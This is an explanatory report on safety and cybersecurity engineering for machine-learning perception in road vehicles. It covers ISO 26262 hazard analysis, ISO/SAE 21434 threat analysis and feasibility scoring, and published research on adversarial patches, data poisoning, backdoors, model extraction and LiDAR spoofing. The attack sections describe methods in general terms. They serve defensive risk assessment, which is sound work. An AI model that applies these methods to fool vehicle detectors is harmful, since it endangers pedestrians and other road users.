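# Safety and cybersecurity engineering for machine learning under functional safety standards

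## Faults, attackers and learned components

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on an electrical, electronic or programmable system working correctly or failing safely. Examples are railway signalling and the interlock that stops a machine when somebody opens the guard. Engineers in this field work to a family of standards derived from IEC 61508, the general standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). These standards deal with parts that wear out and people who make mistakes. Cybersecurity engineering deals with deliberate attacks and has its own standards.

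Failures in a machine learning component can concern both safety and security engineers, because they can hurt people and an attacker can cause them. A program trained on example pictures to recognise pedestrians can miss one because somebody is carrying a carefully printed pattern, or because somebody tampered with the training pictures months earlier. The car then does not brake, even though no part has broken and the code may contain no error.

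In the braking example used here, a camera-based pedestrian detector triggers braking in a level 4 automated vehicle. A level 4 vehicle does all the driving itself under certain conditions, for instance on a given type of road.

### The vocabulary of safety

*An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* describes a hazard as a situation that already contains most of the causes of an accident, so that one or two more are enough to bring it about. For example, a spinning blade with its cover open is a hazard, and an accident happens if someone's hand touches it. In the braking example, the hazard is a vehicle that does not slow down as it approaches a person in its path.

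Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. IEC (2022), in an overview of its own standard, gives the example of an accident that would kill one person about every ten years without added protection. A safety function that cuts the frequency by a factor of 80 reduces this to about once in 800 years, but the accident is just as severe when it happens.

The safety integrity level (SIL) grades how much of this reduction a safety function must provide. SIL 1 covers factors above 10 and up to 100, and each further level multiplies both limits by ten, so SIL 4 covers factors above 10,000 and up to 100,000. The factor of 80 therefore calls for SIL 1. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to actuator. In one of IEC's examples, the function must open a valve within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, at SIL 2 with a risk reduction factor of 150.

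The ISO 26262 series, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles. It defines four automotive safety integrity levels, ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the most stringent. Developers determine the ASIL through hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), and the ASIL determines which requirements and safety measures they must apply.

Safety engineers sort failures into two kinds. Random hardware failures come from degradation, such as a corroded contact or a dead memory cell. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but a manufacturer can measure the failure rate by observing enough parts. Systematic failures come from a mistake in the specification, design, software or maintenance, and the mistake does no harm until certain conditions expose it. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives "some particular combination of inputs" as one such condition. Every copy of the product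 has the same mistake, so a spare unit of the same make does not help.

Systematic failures are a major cause of control-system incidents. IEC cites a British study of 34 such incidents in which 44% had their primary cause in the specification, 15% in design and implementation, and 6% in installation and commissioning. Roughly two thirds of the incidents therefore had their primary cause in place before the system entered service. IEC traces the idea of integrity levels to this problem. Designers in the 1970s had concentrated on random hardware failures, and that focus became too narrow as systems grew more complex.

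When a system detects a fault, it should move to a safe state, a condition in which it no longer poses an unreasonable risk. In an ISO example, a system compares two temperature sensors, treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault and switches to its safe state. This works as long as the sensors fail separately. If one cause shifts both readings together, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system continues to use a false temperature. ISO calls this a common mode failure. The safe state for a press is easy to identify because a stopped press doesn't injure anyone. It is harder to identify for automatic braking, because a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason creates a new hazard.

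### The vocabulary of security

Security engineers begin by identifying the assets to protect. *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), known as ISO/SAE 21434, defines an asset as an object that has value or contributes to value, and whose compromise can lead to damage. In the braking example, the assets include the camera signal, the detector's stored parameters, the training images and the channel through which the manufacturer sends updates. A threat is a way someone could compromise an asset, such as sending a false update through that channel. A security control is a measure that reduces the risk, such as a digital signature that the vehicle checks before installing an update.

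Safety engineers estimate how often something will fail, but security engineers have no comparable rate because attacks are deliberate. Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the procedure in ISO/SAE 21434, instead uses attack feasibility, a rating of how easy an attack is to carry out. The rating requires a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. The most demanding threat model assumes an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it.

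### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A pedestrian detector takes the pixels of a camera image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The vehicle brakes if a box in its path scores above a threshold.

The developers start with arbitrary weights and a large set of images on which people have drawn the correct boxes. They run an image through the network and compute the loss, a number that grows with the gap between the network's output and the human label. They then compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. The training program moves every weight a small step in that direction and repeats the process many times with more images. Afterwards the developers usually freeze the weights, measure the accuracy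 on images held back from training, and install the network in the vehicle.

Developers of a learned pedestrian detector don't write down what a pedestrian looks like. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that the data are in effect the specification, and that this specification will always have gaps. It cites a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. It also lists mislabelled pictures and weak performance on rare cases as sources of error, and advises designers to plan for perception that is never perfect.

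The usual safety methods are hard to apply to learned components. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025), engineers at the test and consulting firm HORIBA MIRA and its parent company, explain in *The Interaction between “Artificial Intelligence” and “the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems”* that developers of conventional safety software break it down into small units and analyse each one. A trained network has no such units. They note that the historical rule was not to use artificial intelligence in safety functions.

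### Four attacks on a learned component

The terms for attacks on machine learning have settled over the past decade. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) has collected them in a taxonomy that separates attacks during training from attacks on a deployed model.

*Evasion* is an attack on a trained model using an adversarial input, which the attacker crafts, digitally or as a physical object, to make the model give a wrong output. The attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels. They then change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, trim the result to the allowed size of change, and repeat. A pattern on a physical object must also work at different distances and angles and in different light. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), from the European Commission's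 Joint Research Centre, describes an example made by the centre's staff, in which a sticker on a stop sign caused a traffic-sign recogniser to take it for an end-of-speed-limit sign.

*Data poisoning* is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. NIST gives the example of plants that use a learned detector to spot attacks on their control systems. Operators often retrain the detector on new plant data because normal signals drift over the years. If an attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, the detector learns to treat such signals as normal and raises no alarm when the real attack comes.

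A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a supplier might train a camera system to find the runway for a landing aircraft, using data to which an attacker has added pictures of runways with a small white square beside the threshold, all labelled "no runway". The system can pass every acceptance test because no test picture contains the square. If someone later paints the square on the ground beside a real threshold, the system fails to detect the runway. The attacker normally needs access to both the training data and the scene in front of the camera.

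*Model extraction* is copying a model by observing its outputs. Someone could buy one car of a fleet, feed pictures to its camera unit on a workbench and train a second network on the recorded outputs until it performs about as well as the original. The copy may be valuable in itself, and Wooderson and colleagues mention theft of proprietary algorithms as a motive. For safety, its use in preparing other attacks is more important. According to NIST, extraction often serves this purpose, because the attacker can compute gradients on the copy and then try the resulting adversarial input on the original, where it often also works.

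Experiments are needed to measure how well each attack works against real vehicles and real training pipelines, but arithmetic can show why the attacks worry safety engineers.

### Random failure and chosen failure

Suppose the detector in the braking example misses pedestrians at random, with a miss rate *p* of one in a million encounters (0.000001). The chance of at least one miss in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 0.1% for 1,000 encounters. A fleet that meets 10 million pedestrians a year should expect about ten misses, spread across places and times. Several will hurt nobody, because the car was slow or the person stepped back. The manufacturer can also support the claimed rate by testing. If the true rate were above one in a million, the detector would have less than a 5% chance of handling 3 million representative encounters without a miss.

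An attacker can search for misses in the same detector, with the same *p*. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries when the attacker sees only the model's outputs. A thousand random draws from ordinary traffic would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including a miss. The search does better because each answer guides the next query, and because the attacker can use images that never occur in ordinary traffic.

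Suppose the attacker prints the pattern the search found and hangs it at one crossing where the fleet's cars meet 200 pedestrians a day. If it works only half the time, the fleet misses 100 pedestrians a day at that crossing, as many as it would miss at random everywhere in ten years. The attacker can also pick a crossing with fast traffic and a poor line of sight.

The two figures do not contradict each other, because they measure different things:

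- random failure: the probability, over inputs *x* that arise in ordinary use, that the output for *x* is wrong;
- chosen failure: the probability, over the same inputs, that *some* permitted change *δ* exists for which the output for *x* + *δ* is wrong.

The probability that a learned component fails can be one in a million in normal operation and close to one when an attacker alters its inputs. Such inputs hardly ever occur without an attacker, so they add almost nothing to the first probability, and the 3 million test encounters give almost no information about the second.

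Attacks also weaken redundancy. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in a million, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million million encounters. Fog already undermines that independence, and an attacker can undermine it deliberately. Separately trained models tend to draw similar boundaries between classes, so an input that fools one often fools another. Adding a sensor that relies on different physics, such as radar, makes an attack harder, but the miss rates still can't simply be multiplied, because some attacks listed by NIST target several kinds of input at once.

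A weakness that an attacker exploits in a learned component resembles a hidden software bug, since both are present in every copy and show up only for certain inputs. They differ in how often the triggering input occurs. Ordinary operation triggers a bug at some rate, which an analyst can try to estimate. An attacker chooses how often to trigger the weakness, so a risk figure calculated as severity times frequency lacks one of its two factors.

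The attacker can also fail many times with little consequence. According to NIST, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. Wooderson and colleagues describe the contest as uneven because a manufacturer has limited time to find weaknesses before sign-off, while attackers have the whole service life of the vehicle and "only need to be successful once".

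The calculation favours the attacker in two places. Querying a model on a computer takes almost no effort, whereas each attempt against a moving car takes work and may attract attention, and the 50% success rate at the crossing is an assumption. The real-world evasion attacks that NIST describes involve identity fraud and phishing pages, and the attackers mostly used wigs, masks, cropping and blurring. The successful attacks on commercial vehicles that JRC reports took place in controlled environments. The calculation still shows that a low random failure rate, however well tested, is not evidence of resistance to attack.

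### Paired standards

Each sector has one set of documents for safety and another for cybersecurity. IEC 61508 is the general safety standard, and sector standards such as IEC 61511 for the process industry and IEC 62061 for machinery apply it. For road vehicles, the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 replaced SAE J3061 in 2021. Its normative references include part 3 of the safety standard ISO 26262, which contains the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), so the two standards have at least one formal link. ISO has listed ISO 26262 for revision since July 2024. In aviation, RTCA in the US and EUROCAE in Europe publish matching documents under DO and ED numbers respectively.

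Documents specific to machine learning are newer. Wooderson and colleagues name two, both from 2024: the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, written in the context of IEC 61508, and ISO/PAS 8800, which supplements ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

| Sector | Functional safety | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Aviation | SAE ARP4754 and ARP4761 for aircraft and systems, DO-178 / ED-12 for software | DO-326 / ED-202 |
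| Industrial automation | IEC 61508, with IEC 61511 (process) and IEC 62061 (machinery) | IEC 62443 |

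## How hazard analysis and threat analysis work together in road vehicles

A manufacturer that follows the road vehicle standards analyses the braking example twice. Safety engineers carry out the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), and cybersecurity engineers carry out the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Both start from the *item*, which ISO/SAE defines as one or more components that implement a function at vehicle level. Here the item consists of the camera, the computer that runs the pedestrian detector, the planning software and the brakes. Both analyses take place in the concept phase, before detailed design, and their results become requirements for the rest of the project.

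### Rating a hazard

In HARA, the safety team combines a malfunction of the item with a driving situation to form a hazardous event. In the braking example, the vehicle fails to brake (the malfunction) while a person crosses the street ahead in town (the situation). The team does not estimate how often the malfunction occurs. It assumes that it has occurred and rates three things:

- Severity (S) is how badly people get hurt, from S0 for no injuries to S3 for fatal injuries or life-threatening ones that the victim may not survive.
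- Exposure (E) is how likely the vehicle is to be in the driving situation, from E0 for a practically impossible one to E4 for one that arises on almost every drive. A situation that most drivers meet less than once a year is E1.
- Controllability (C) is how well people can still avoid the harm, from C0 for events that are controllable in general to C3 for those that are difficult or impossible to control. ISO lets the team count on pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers here, as well as on the vehicle's own driver.

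A table in part 3 of ISO 26262 converts the three ratings into either an ASIL or QM (quality management). QM means that the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough.

| Severity | Controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | C1 | QM | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | C2 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | C3 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2 | C1 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | C2 | QM | QM | A | B |
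| S2 | C3 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 | C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S3 | C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 | C3 | A | B | C | D |

If the three digits add up to 10, the table gives ASIL D. Each point less lowers the result by one level, down to ASIL A at 7, and any lower sum gives QM.

For the crossing in town, a collision at 50 km/h can kill, so severity is S3. Vehicles in towns meet crossing pedestrians on almost every trip, so exposure is E4. A level 4 vehicle has no driver watching the road, and a pedestrian who expects the car to stop has little time to jump back, so controllability is C3. Together, these ratings give ASIL D. The team then writes a safety goal, a top-level safety requirement such as "the vehicle brakes in time for any person in its path", and assigns the ASIL to it. Requirements derived from the goal inherit this ASIL, unless the team splits a requirement between independent elements,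 which can then have lower ASILs.

### Rating a threat

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists TARA's seven activities in the order below. In the braking example, the threat is an adversarial patch, a printed adversarial input that the attacker places in the scene.

1. *Asset identification.* The team lists what needs protection and which property matters, usually confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also describes the damage scenario, the harm to a road user that follows if the property is lost. One asset is the detector's list of objects. If the list loses its integrity and omits a pedestrian, the vehicle may hit her.
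2. *Threat scenario identification.* The team describes what could compromise the asset. Here, somebody hangs a patch beside a crossing so that the detector overlooks people near it.
3. *Impact rating.* The team rates the damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. A pedestrian's death is a severe safety impact.
4. *Attack path analysis.* The team works out the attacker's actions in order. The attacker buys a camera unit, copies the detector by querying it, computes a pattern on the copy, prints it and hangs it at the crossing.
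5. *Attack feasibility rating.* The team rates how easy each path is, from very low to high. Where several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard's example uses the highest rating.
6. *Risk value determination.* The team combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5, for instance with a matrix.
7. *Risk treatment decision.* The team avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk. To reduce it, the team sets a cybersecurity goal, such as "printed patterns do not stop the vehicle from detecting people". If it shares the risk, or retains it on the strength of assumptions, it records the reasons as a cybersecurity claim.

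The patch fits the first two steps less neatly than a conventional attack does. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, work through the standard's headlamp example. The attacker enters through a Bluetooth interface, moves across a chain of control units and forges the signal that switches the lamps. The headlamps go out at night and the car hits a tree. Unlike this attack, a patch corrupts no message inside the vehicle. The camera delivers an accurate picture of a street with a poster in it, and the network performs exactly the calculation its weights prescribe. The threat appears in the analysis only if the team treats the correctness of the detector's output as an asset, not just signals, keys and software.

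In its third step, TARA draws directly on HARA. ISO/SAE 21434 takes its safety impact ratings from the severity classes in part 3 of ISO 26262, with S0 corresponding to negligible, S1 to moderate, S2 to major and S3 to severe. The security team can therefore reuse the safety team's severity rating. The financial, operational and privacy ratings have no equivalent in HARA.

### Rating the patch attack

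ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe how to rate feasibility. One of its annexes gives three example methods, and Breier and Hou compare them for attacks that require physical access.

The simplest method rates an attack only by its vector. Network attacks are rated high, attacks from an adjacent network are rated medium, local attacks low and physical attacks very low. These categories come from computer security and fit a poster badly. Somebody has to go to the crossing in person, which suggests "physical" and a very low rating. But that person never touches the vehicle, and the camera sees the pattern from many metres away, which is closer to "adjacent" and a medium rating. For a severe impact, the standard's example matrix gives a risk value of 2 if the rating is very low and 4 if it is medium.

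The second method uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scheme for rating software vulnerabilities. It multiplies 8.22 by four factors for attack vector, attack complexity, required privileges and user interaction. A physical vector has the value 0.20, and the other three factors multiply to at most 0.556, so the score cannot exceed 0.91. Scores up to 1.05 count as very low, so an attack that the team classes as physical always gets that rating, however weak the component is.

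The third method measures attack potential, the effort that an attack takes. The team scores five factors and adds the scores. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The scores below are illustrative and apply the standard's example values to the braking example.

| Factor | Attacker develops the patch in six months | Attacker develops it in one month | Attacker prints a published patch |
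|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 6 (expert) | 0 (layman) |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 (public) | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 0 (unlimited) | 0 (unlimited) |
| Equipment | 4 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) | 0 (standard) |
| Total | 27 | 14 | 0 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium | High |
| Risk value with severe impact | 2 | 4 | 5 |

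The patch and the detector are the same in all three columns, but the risk value ranges from 2 to 5. Breier and Hou found similar variation for an electromagnetic attack on a control unit's start-up check. The attack scored 27 points for the first attacker and 11, 15 or 21 for someone repeating a published procedure, depending on their access to the unit. These scores cover all four ratings.

They recommend rating an attack path for someone who repeats a known attack, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade and attack procedures become available in that time. Their rule concerns attacks on chips, but the reasoning applies even more to a patch, because an attacker can share it as an image file. The right-hand column assumes that the published pattern works on this detector at realistic distances and angles, which only experiments can establish.

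Even an agreed risk value does not determine what the manufacturer must do. Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci point out in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* that the standard sets no thresholds for intervention. Two manufacturers can therefore find the same risk in the same kind of item and treat it differently.

### One event, two ratings

Exposure and attack feasibility are both proxies for likelihood, but one can be low when the other is high. Suppose the manufacturer also sells a version of the vehicle that drives itself only on motorways, where pedestrians are banned. Most drivers meet a pedestrian in their lane there less than once a year, so exposure is E1. The collision would be fatal and nobody in the vehicle is watching the road, so severity is S3 and controllability is C3. These ratings give ASIL A, the lowest of the four levels.

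An attacker can create this situation deliberately by leaving a car in the lane with a patch on its rear. Anyone who stops to help is then on foot in front of the approaching vehicles. If the attacker can print a published patch, the security team rates the same event as severe and highly feasible, which gives the highest risk value of 5. Exposure measures how often ordinary traffic produces a situation, so the exposure rating is correct for accidents but almost irrelevant to attacks.

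When an attacker can stage a situation, it is more sensible to leave its exposure class unchanged and rate the attack in TARA, as long as the safety team sees the result and does not treat ASIL A as a complete rating of the event's risk. Attackers can stage a great many situations, so raising the exposure class of each one would move most events with S3 and C3 to ASIL D, and the scale would no longer help engineers set priorities. The additional work would also go largely into preventing faults, but an adversarial patch can work without one.

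In town the difference is harder to see, because ordinary crossings already put the safety goal at ASIL D, and a goal that covers several hazardous events takes the highest ASIL among them. A team could still lower the rating by defining the situation too narrowly, for instance as "a pedestrian crosses beside a panel with an adversarial pattern", which would be rated E1 and therefore ASIL A. Part 3 of ISO 26262 prohibits a level of detail that lowers the ASIL inappropriately, and ISO lists the choice of situations among the points a HARA reviewer should examine.

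Controllability has no direct counterpart in TARA, because ISO/SAE 21434 expresses risk only in terms of attack feasibility and impact. If the team judges that an attentive driver can easily step in when a driver-assistance version of the braking function fails, the rating is S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B instead of D. In TARA, the impact of a fatal collision is severe in both versions.

Leaving controllability out of the threat analysis is the cautious choice. A controllability rating describes what drivers can usually manage, but an attacker can pick a bend or a dark stretch of road where the driver has no time to react. A level 4 vehicle has no driver to rely on, so this difference between the two methods mostly disappears.

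### What the two teams must tell each other

The main duty to exchange information is in ISO 26262-2, clause 5.4.2.3, which requires organisations to set up and maintain effective communication channels between functional safety, cybersecurity and other related disciplines. The clause gives two examples of what to communicate: a cybersecurity issue that might violate a safety goal or safety requirement, and a cybersecurity requirement that might compete with a safety requirement. The patch is an example of the first.

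Annex E of the same part gives guidance on this exchange. It is informative, so manufacturers can comply without following it. For the concept phase, it suggests that safety engineers analyse cybersecurity threats as hazards, to make the HARA more complete, and give the security team their hazards and the associated risks. It also suggests sharing how the system will react to a detected attack, because the reaction can affect a safety goal. For instance, if the vehicle switched off its camera whenever it detected a possible patch, it would also stop detecting pedestrians.

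During development, the annex covers the side effects of security measures on the safety design, such as a loss of independence between two channels. In production and operation, it covers design changes that follow a security incident. It lets each organisation decide how safety and security activities interact.

In the braking example, a short exchange at the concept stage could be useful. The safety team passes on the event "no braking for a person in the path, S3". The security team replies that a printed pattern can cause this event without any fault, works on every vehicle with the same network, and can stay in place for days. The safety team then knows that its estimates of random failures do not cover this cause and a second camera running the same network would not help.

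Ward (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a message to a system safety mailing list, observed that the ISO 26262 duty sits among the requirements for a safety culture. He added that SAE J3061, the earlier cybersecurity guide, had detailed examples of how the two processes interact, and that the draft of ISO/SAE 21434 did not yet have an equivalent. One objective of the published edition is to manage the interactions between cybersecurity and related processes. On specific risks, ISO/SAE notes only that coordination with other disciplines "can support" the analysis.

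Costantino and colleagues counted 15 citations of ISO 26262 in ISO/SAE 21434, more than of any other standard, and only two of SAE J3061. They also compared the standards clause by clause and found common elements such as a culture requirement, information sharing, audits and a documented case. This shared structure makes it easy to run both processes in one company, but it doesn't include a rule for turning a high risk value from TARA into a safety requirement, or for deciding which analysis takes priority when their ratings differ.

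### A combined workflow for neural networks

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, propose running HARA and TARA side by side for camera-based perception in vehicles of levels 3 and 4. Level 3 vehicles also drive themselves, but a driver must take over on request. Both analyses start from a shared definition of the item, then identify hazards and threats, rate them and end with mitigation. The researchers apply the workflow to five limitations of deep neural networks, which they take from an earlier taxonomy:

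| Limitation | Hazard in the HARA | Threat in the TARA | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The network misses objects in unfamiliar conditions | An unfamiliar object makes the network fail | Medium | High |
| Efficiency | Slow perception delays braking or steering | Fast-changing scenes slow the network down | Medium | Medium |
| Explainability | Developers cannot trace errors, so failure modes stay hidden | An attacker causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium | Medium |
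| Plausibility | False obstacles trigger a wrong manoeuvre | An object that makes no sense in the scene causes a wrong decision | Low | Medium |
| Robustness | Crafted inputs cause a crash or a missed detection | A sticker on a vehicle makes the road look empty | Medium | High |

The table shows why one analysis is not enough. The researchers judge that implausible outputs have a relatively low safety impact but a higher security risk, because an attacker can provoke them on purpose. A lack of robustness matters in both analyses, since sensitivity to small changes both causes accidental errors and helps attackers. They also rate two other robustness threats as high risk, a crafted object placed in the scene and manipulated images uploaded into the training data. The latter, a poisoning attack, is the only threat they consider highly feasible.

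Pavlitska and colleagues state that they based the risk levels on their own judgment, without incident data or validation by several experts. The table is therefore a worked example of the method, not evidence of how large the risks are.

Some of the reasons behind the ratings are also questionable. The two threats under generalisation receive medium feasibility because they involve a "rare input", but an input that is rare in traffic is not necessarily hard for an attacker to produce. This brings exposure back into a rating meant to measure effort. The researchers set aside the training pipeline as an asset that the five limitations do not directly affect, although their poisoning threat attacks the training data. They rate the plausibility hazard C2 because a driver might regain control, but this does not apply to the level 4 vehicle in the braking example.

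The HARA produces an ASIL and a safety goal, and the TARA produces a risk level and a treatment. No step in the workflow uses one analysis to correct the other. The robustness safety goal requires perception models to withstand adversarial manipulation, but it does not specify a threat model or an acceptable failure rate, so a test engineer could not tell whether a detector meets it. The paper's overview of standards also gives the wrong date for ISO/PAS 8800, the road vehicle document on AI safety, which was published in December 2024, not 2022.

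### Assurance levels and targeted feasibility

Engineers have long wanted a security equivalent of the ASIL, a single grade for how much work a supplier must do on a component. The cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), described in an annex of ISO/SAE 21434, partly meets this need. It runs from CAL1 to CAL4. According to Wooderson's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), a CAL sets how broadly and deeply engineers carry out their cybersecurity activities. The team determines a CAL for each cybersecurity goal from the impact rating and the attack vector. The requirements below that goal inherit the level, and engineers develop each element of the vehicle to the highest CAL among its requirements. The manufacturer must meet the requirements of ISO/SAE 21434 whatever the CAL.

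A CAL is inherited in the same way as an ASIL. An ASIL depends on severity, exposure and controllability, and it sets both the rigour of development and numerical targets for hardware, such as a random failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D. A CAL covers only the rigour of the process and does not specify how hard the finished component must be to attack.

A high ASIL does not make up for that missing figure. Breier and Hou cite experiments in which researchers disturbed lockstep microcontrollers certified to ASIL D. These chips run the same program on two cores and compare the results. The comparison catches a fault in one core but does not by itself protect against an attacker who deliberately injects faults.

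The CAL also depends on the attack vector, so it shares its weakness. In the standard's example, a severe impact with a physical vector gives CAL2, the lowest level for that impact. If the team classes the patch as a physical attack, a threat that could kill pedestrians receives less scrutiny than a remote attack with the same consequence. Breier and Hou raise this objection for attacks on chips, where the vector does not show how well a component resists attack.

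Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) is meant to supply the missing measure of strength. It is the feasibility rating an attack should have after the manufacturer adds its security controls. For the patch, a carmaker could ask the camera supplier for a TAF of "low", which means the attack must score at least 20 points on the attack potential scale. A customer and a supplier can use this figure in a contract, whereas a CAL would only specify how thoroughly the supplier should work.

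The figure is useful only if evidence supports it. Breier and Hou propose giving an attack step no credit for a component's resistance until the required evidence exists, and they do not count a description of the countermeasures as evidence. In the braking example, a supplier's claim that it trained the network to resist patches could not lower the feasibility rating. The supplier would have to show test results from attacks on the finished detector, including adaptive attacks.

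A separate document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, is to define both concepts in more detail. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is less formal than a full standard and is valid for three years, with one possible three-year extension. The joint ISO and SAE working group began the project in November 2022. According to GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025), a draft reduced the CAL scale to three levels, called Basic, Intermediate and Advanced, and placed TAF in an informative annex, which would make it optional for manufacturers.

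The document does not appear to be out yet. In December 2025, Wooderson expected publication in the first quarter of 2026. The catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards institute, lists it as a draft with an edition date of July 2026 (*Road vehicles*, 2026), and Breier and Hou describe it as "under publication".

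## How feasible attacks on vehicle perception are

In the braking example, the risk value of the adversarial patch ranged from 2 to 5, depending on how much effort the security team expected the attack to take. Researchers have since attacked traffic signs, lane markings, laser sensors and whole driving models, and their results help show which effort estimates are realistic.

### Scoring the attacker's effort

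The attack-potential method, which gave the patch its scores, comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. More points mean a harder attack and lower feasibility. The five factors cover the following:

- *Elapsed time* covers finding a weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out.
- *Expertise* runs from a layman to several experts. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes an expert as somebody familiar with security algorithms, hardware, attack techniques and cryptography, which leaves open how to rate a specialist in machine learning.
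- *Knowledge of the item* reflects how closely the manufacturer guards the information that the attacker needs.
- *Window of opportunity* is the access that the attacker has to the target, and for how long.
- *Equipment* runs from standard tools to several custom-built devices.

The table below gives the example points, as Breier and Hou list them, and applies them to LiDAR spoofing. A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional point cloud. A spoofer shines a second laser into the sensor to add points where there is no object, or to erase the points of a real one. The scores in the two right-hand columns are illustrative.

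| Factor | Points per level | Team develops a spoofer | Expert rebuilds a published one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 | 17 | 4 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 1 |
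| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | | 33 | 18 |
| Feasibility | | Very low | Medium |

Knowledge scores zero because a roadside attacker needs only the sensor's publicly available scan pattern and no access to the model, according to *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on LiDAR perception. Even the rebuilt spoofer takes more effort than printing a patch from a published file, which scored 0 in total, because someone has to build the device and operate it beside the road.

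### Stickers on signs, patches on roads

In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and others showed that simple stickers on a stop sign could mislead a traffic-sign recogniser. They reported a success rate of 63.5% against the model they designed the stickers for and 18.9% against other models. In 2021 Takami Sato and others used the road surface instead. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes their attack as using dirty road patterns to mislead lane detection, on which automated lane centring depends.

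These teams worked mainly with research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four production car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They reproduced three published sticker attacks, including Eykholt's, and designed each one against two public recognisers. They drove the cars past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park. Not every car recognises both signs, so they tested 30 combinations, three times each.

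The attacks succeeded in 6 of the 90 runs (6.67%), while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models. All six successes were against one car's stop-sign function, where two combinations worked every time. The published transfer rates did not predict which attack would work. One of the two successful combinations used Eykholt's attack, which had the lowest published rate of the three, while the attack with the highest, 89.8%, failed in every run.

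Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the cars' memory of signs they have detected. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If a sticker works with probability 0.9 at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign for the whole approach with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 0.5 per moment, the probability is about 0.1%. Memory helps an attack that uses a fake sign, because one detection is enough. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for memory, some published success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model.

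Memory does not explain which cars resisted, however. The car that the stickers fooled remembers stop signs, and the only car that does not remember them resisted every attack. Four cars are too few to separate the effect of memory from differences between the recognisers.

### LiDAR spoofing at driving speed

Early LiDAR spoofing did little against a complete perception system. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, a 2019 study, replayed recorded spoofing signals against Baidu Apollo, a driving software platform, and produced no false obstacle. The spoofed traces had far fewer points than a real car produces and covered a much narrower angle. Attackers have since overcome these limits. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), the first attacks injected a few hundred points, but the strongest can now corrupt about 7,000, or 99% of the points within an 83° field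 of view.

Earlier physical tests of LiDAR spoofing had not gone above 5 km/h or beyond 15 metres. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) used a roadside device that could aim at a vehicle driving at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. It erased objects with a success rate of at least 96% until the vehicle was 20 metres away, which they give as the braking distance at that speed, so an obstacle would reappear too late for the vehicle to stop.

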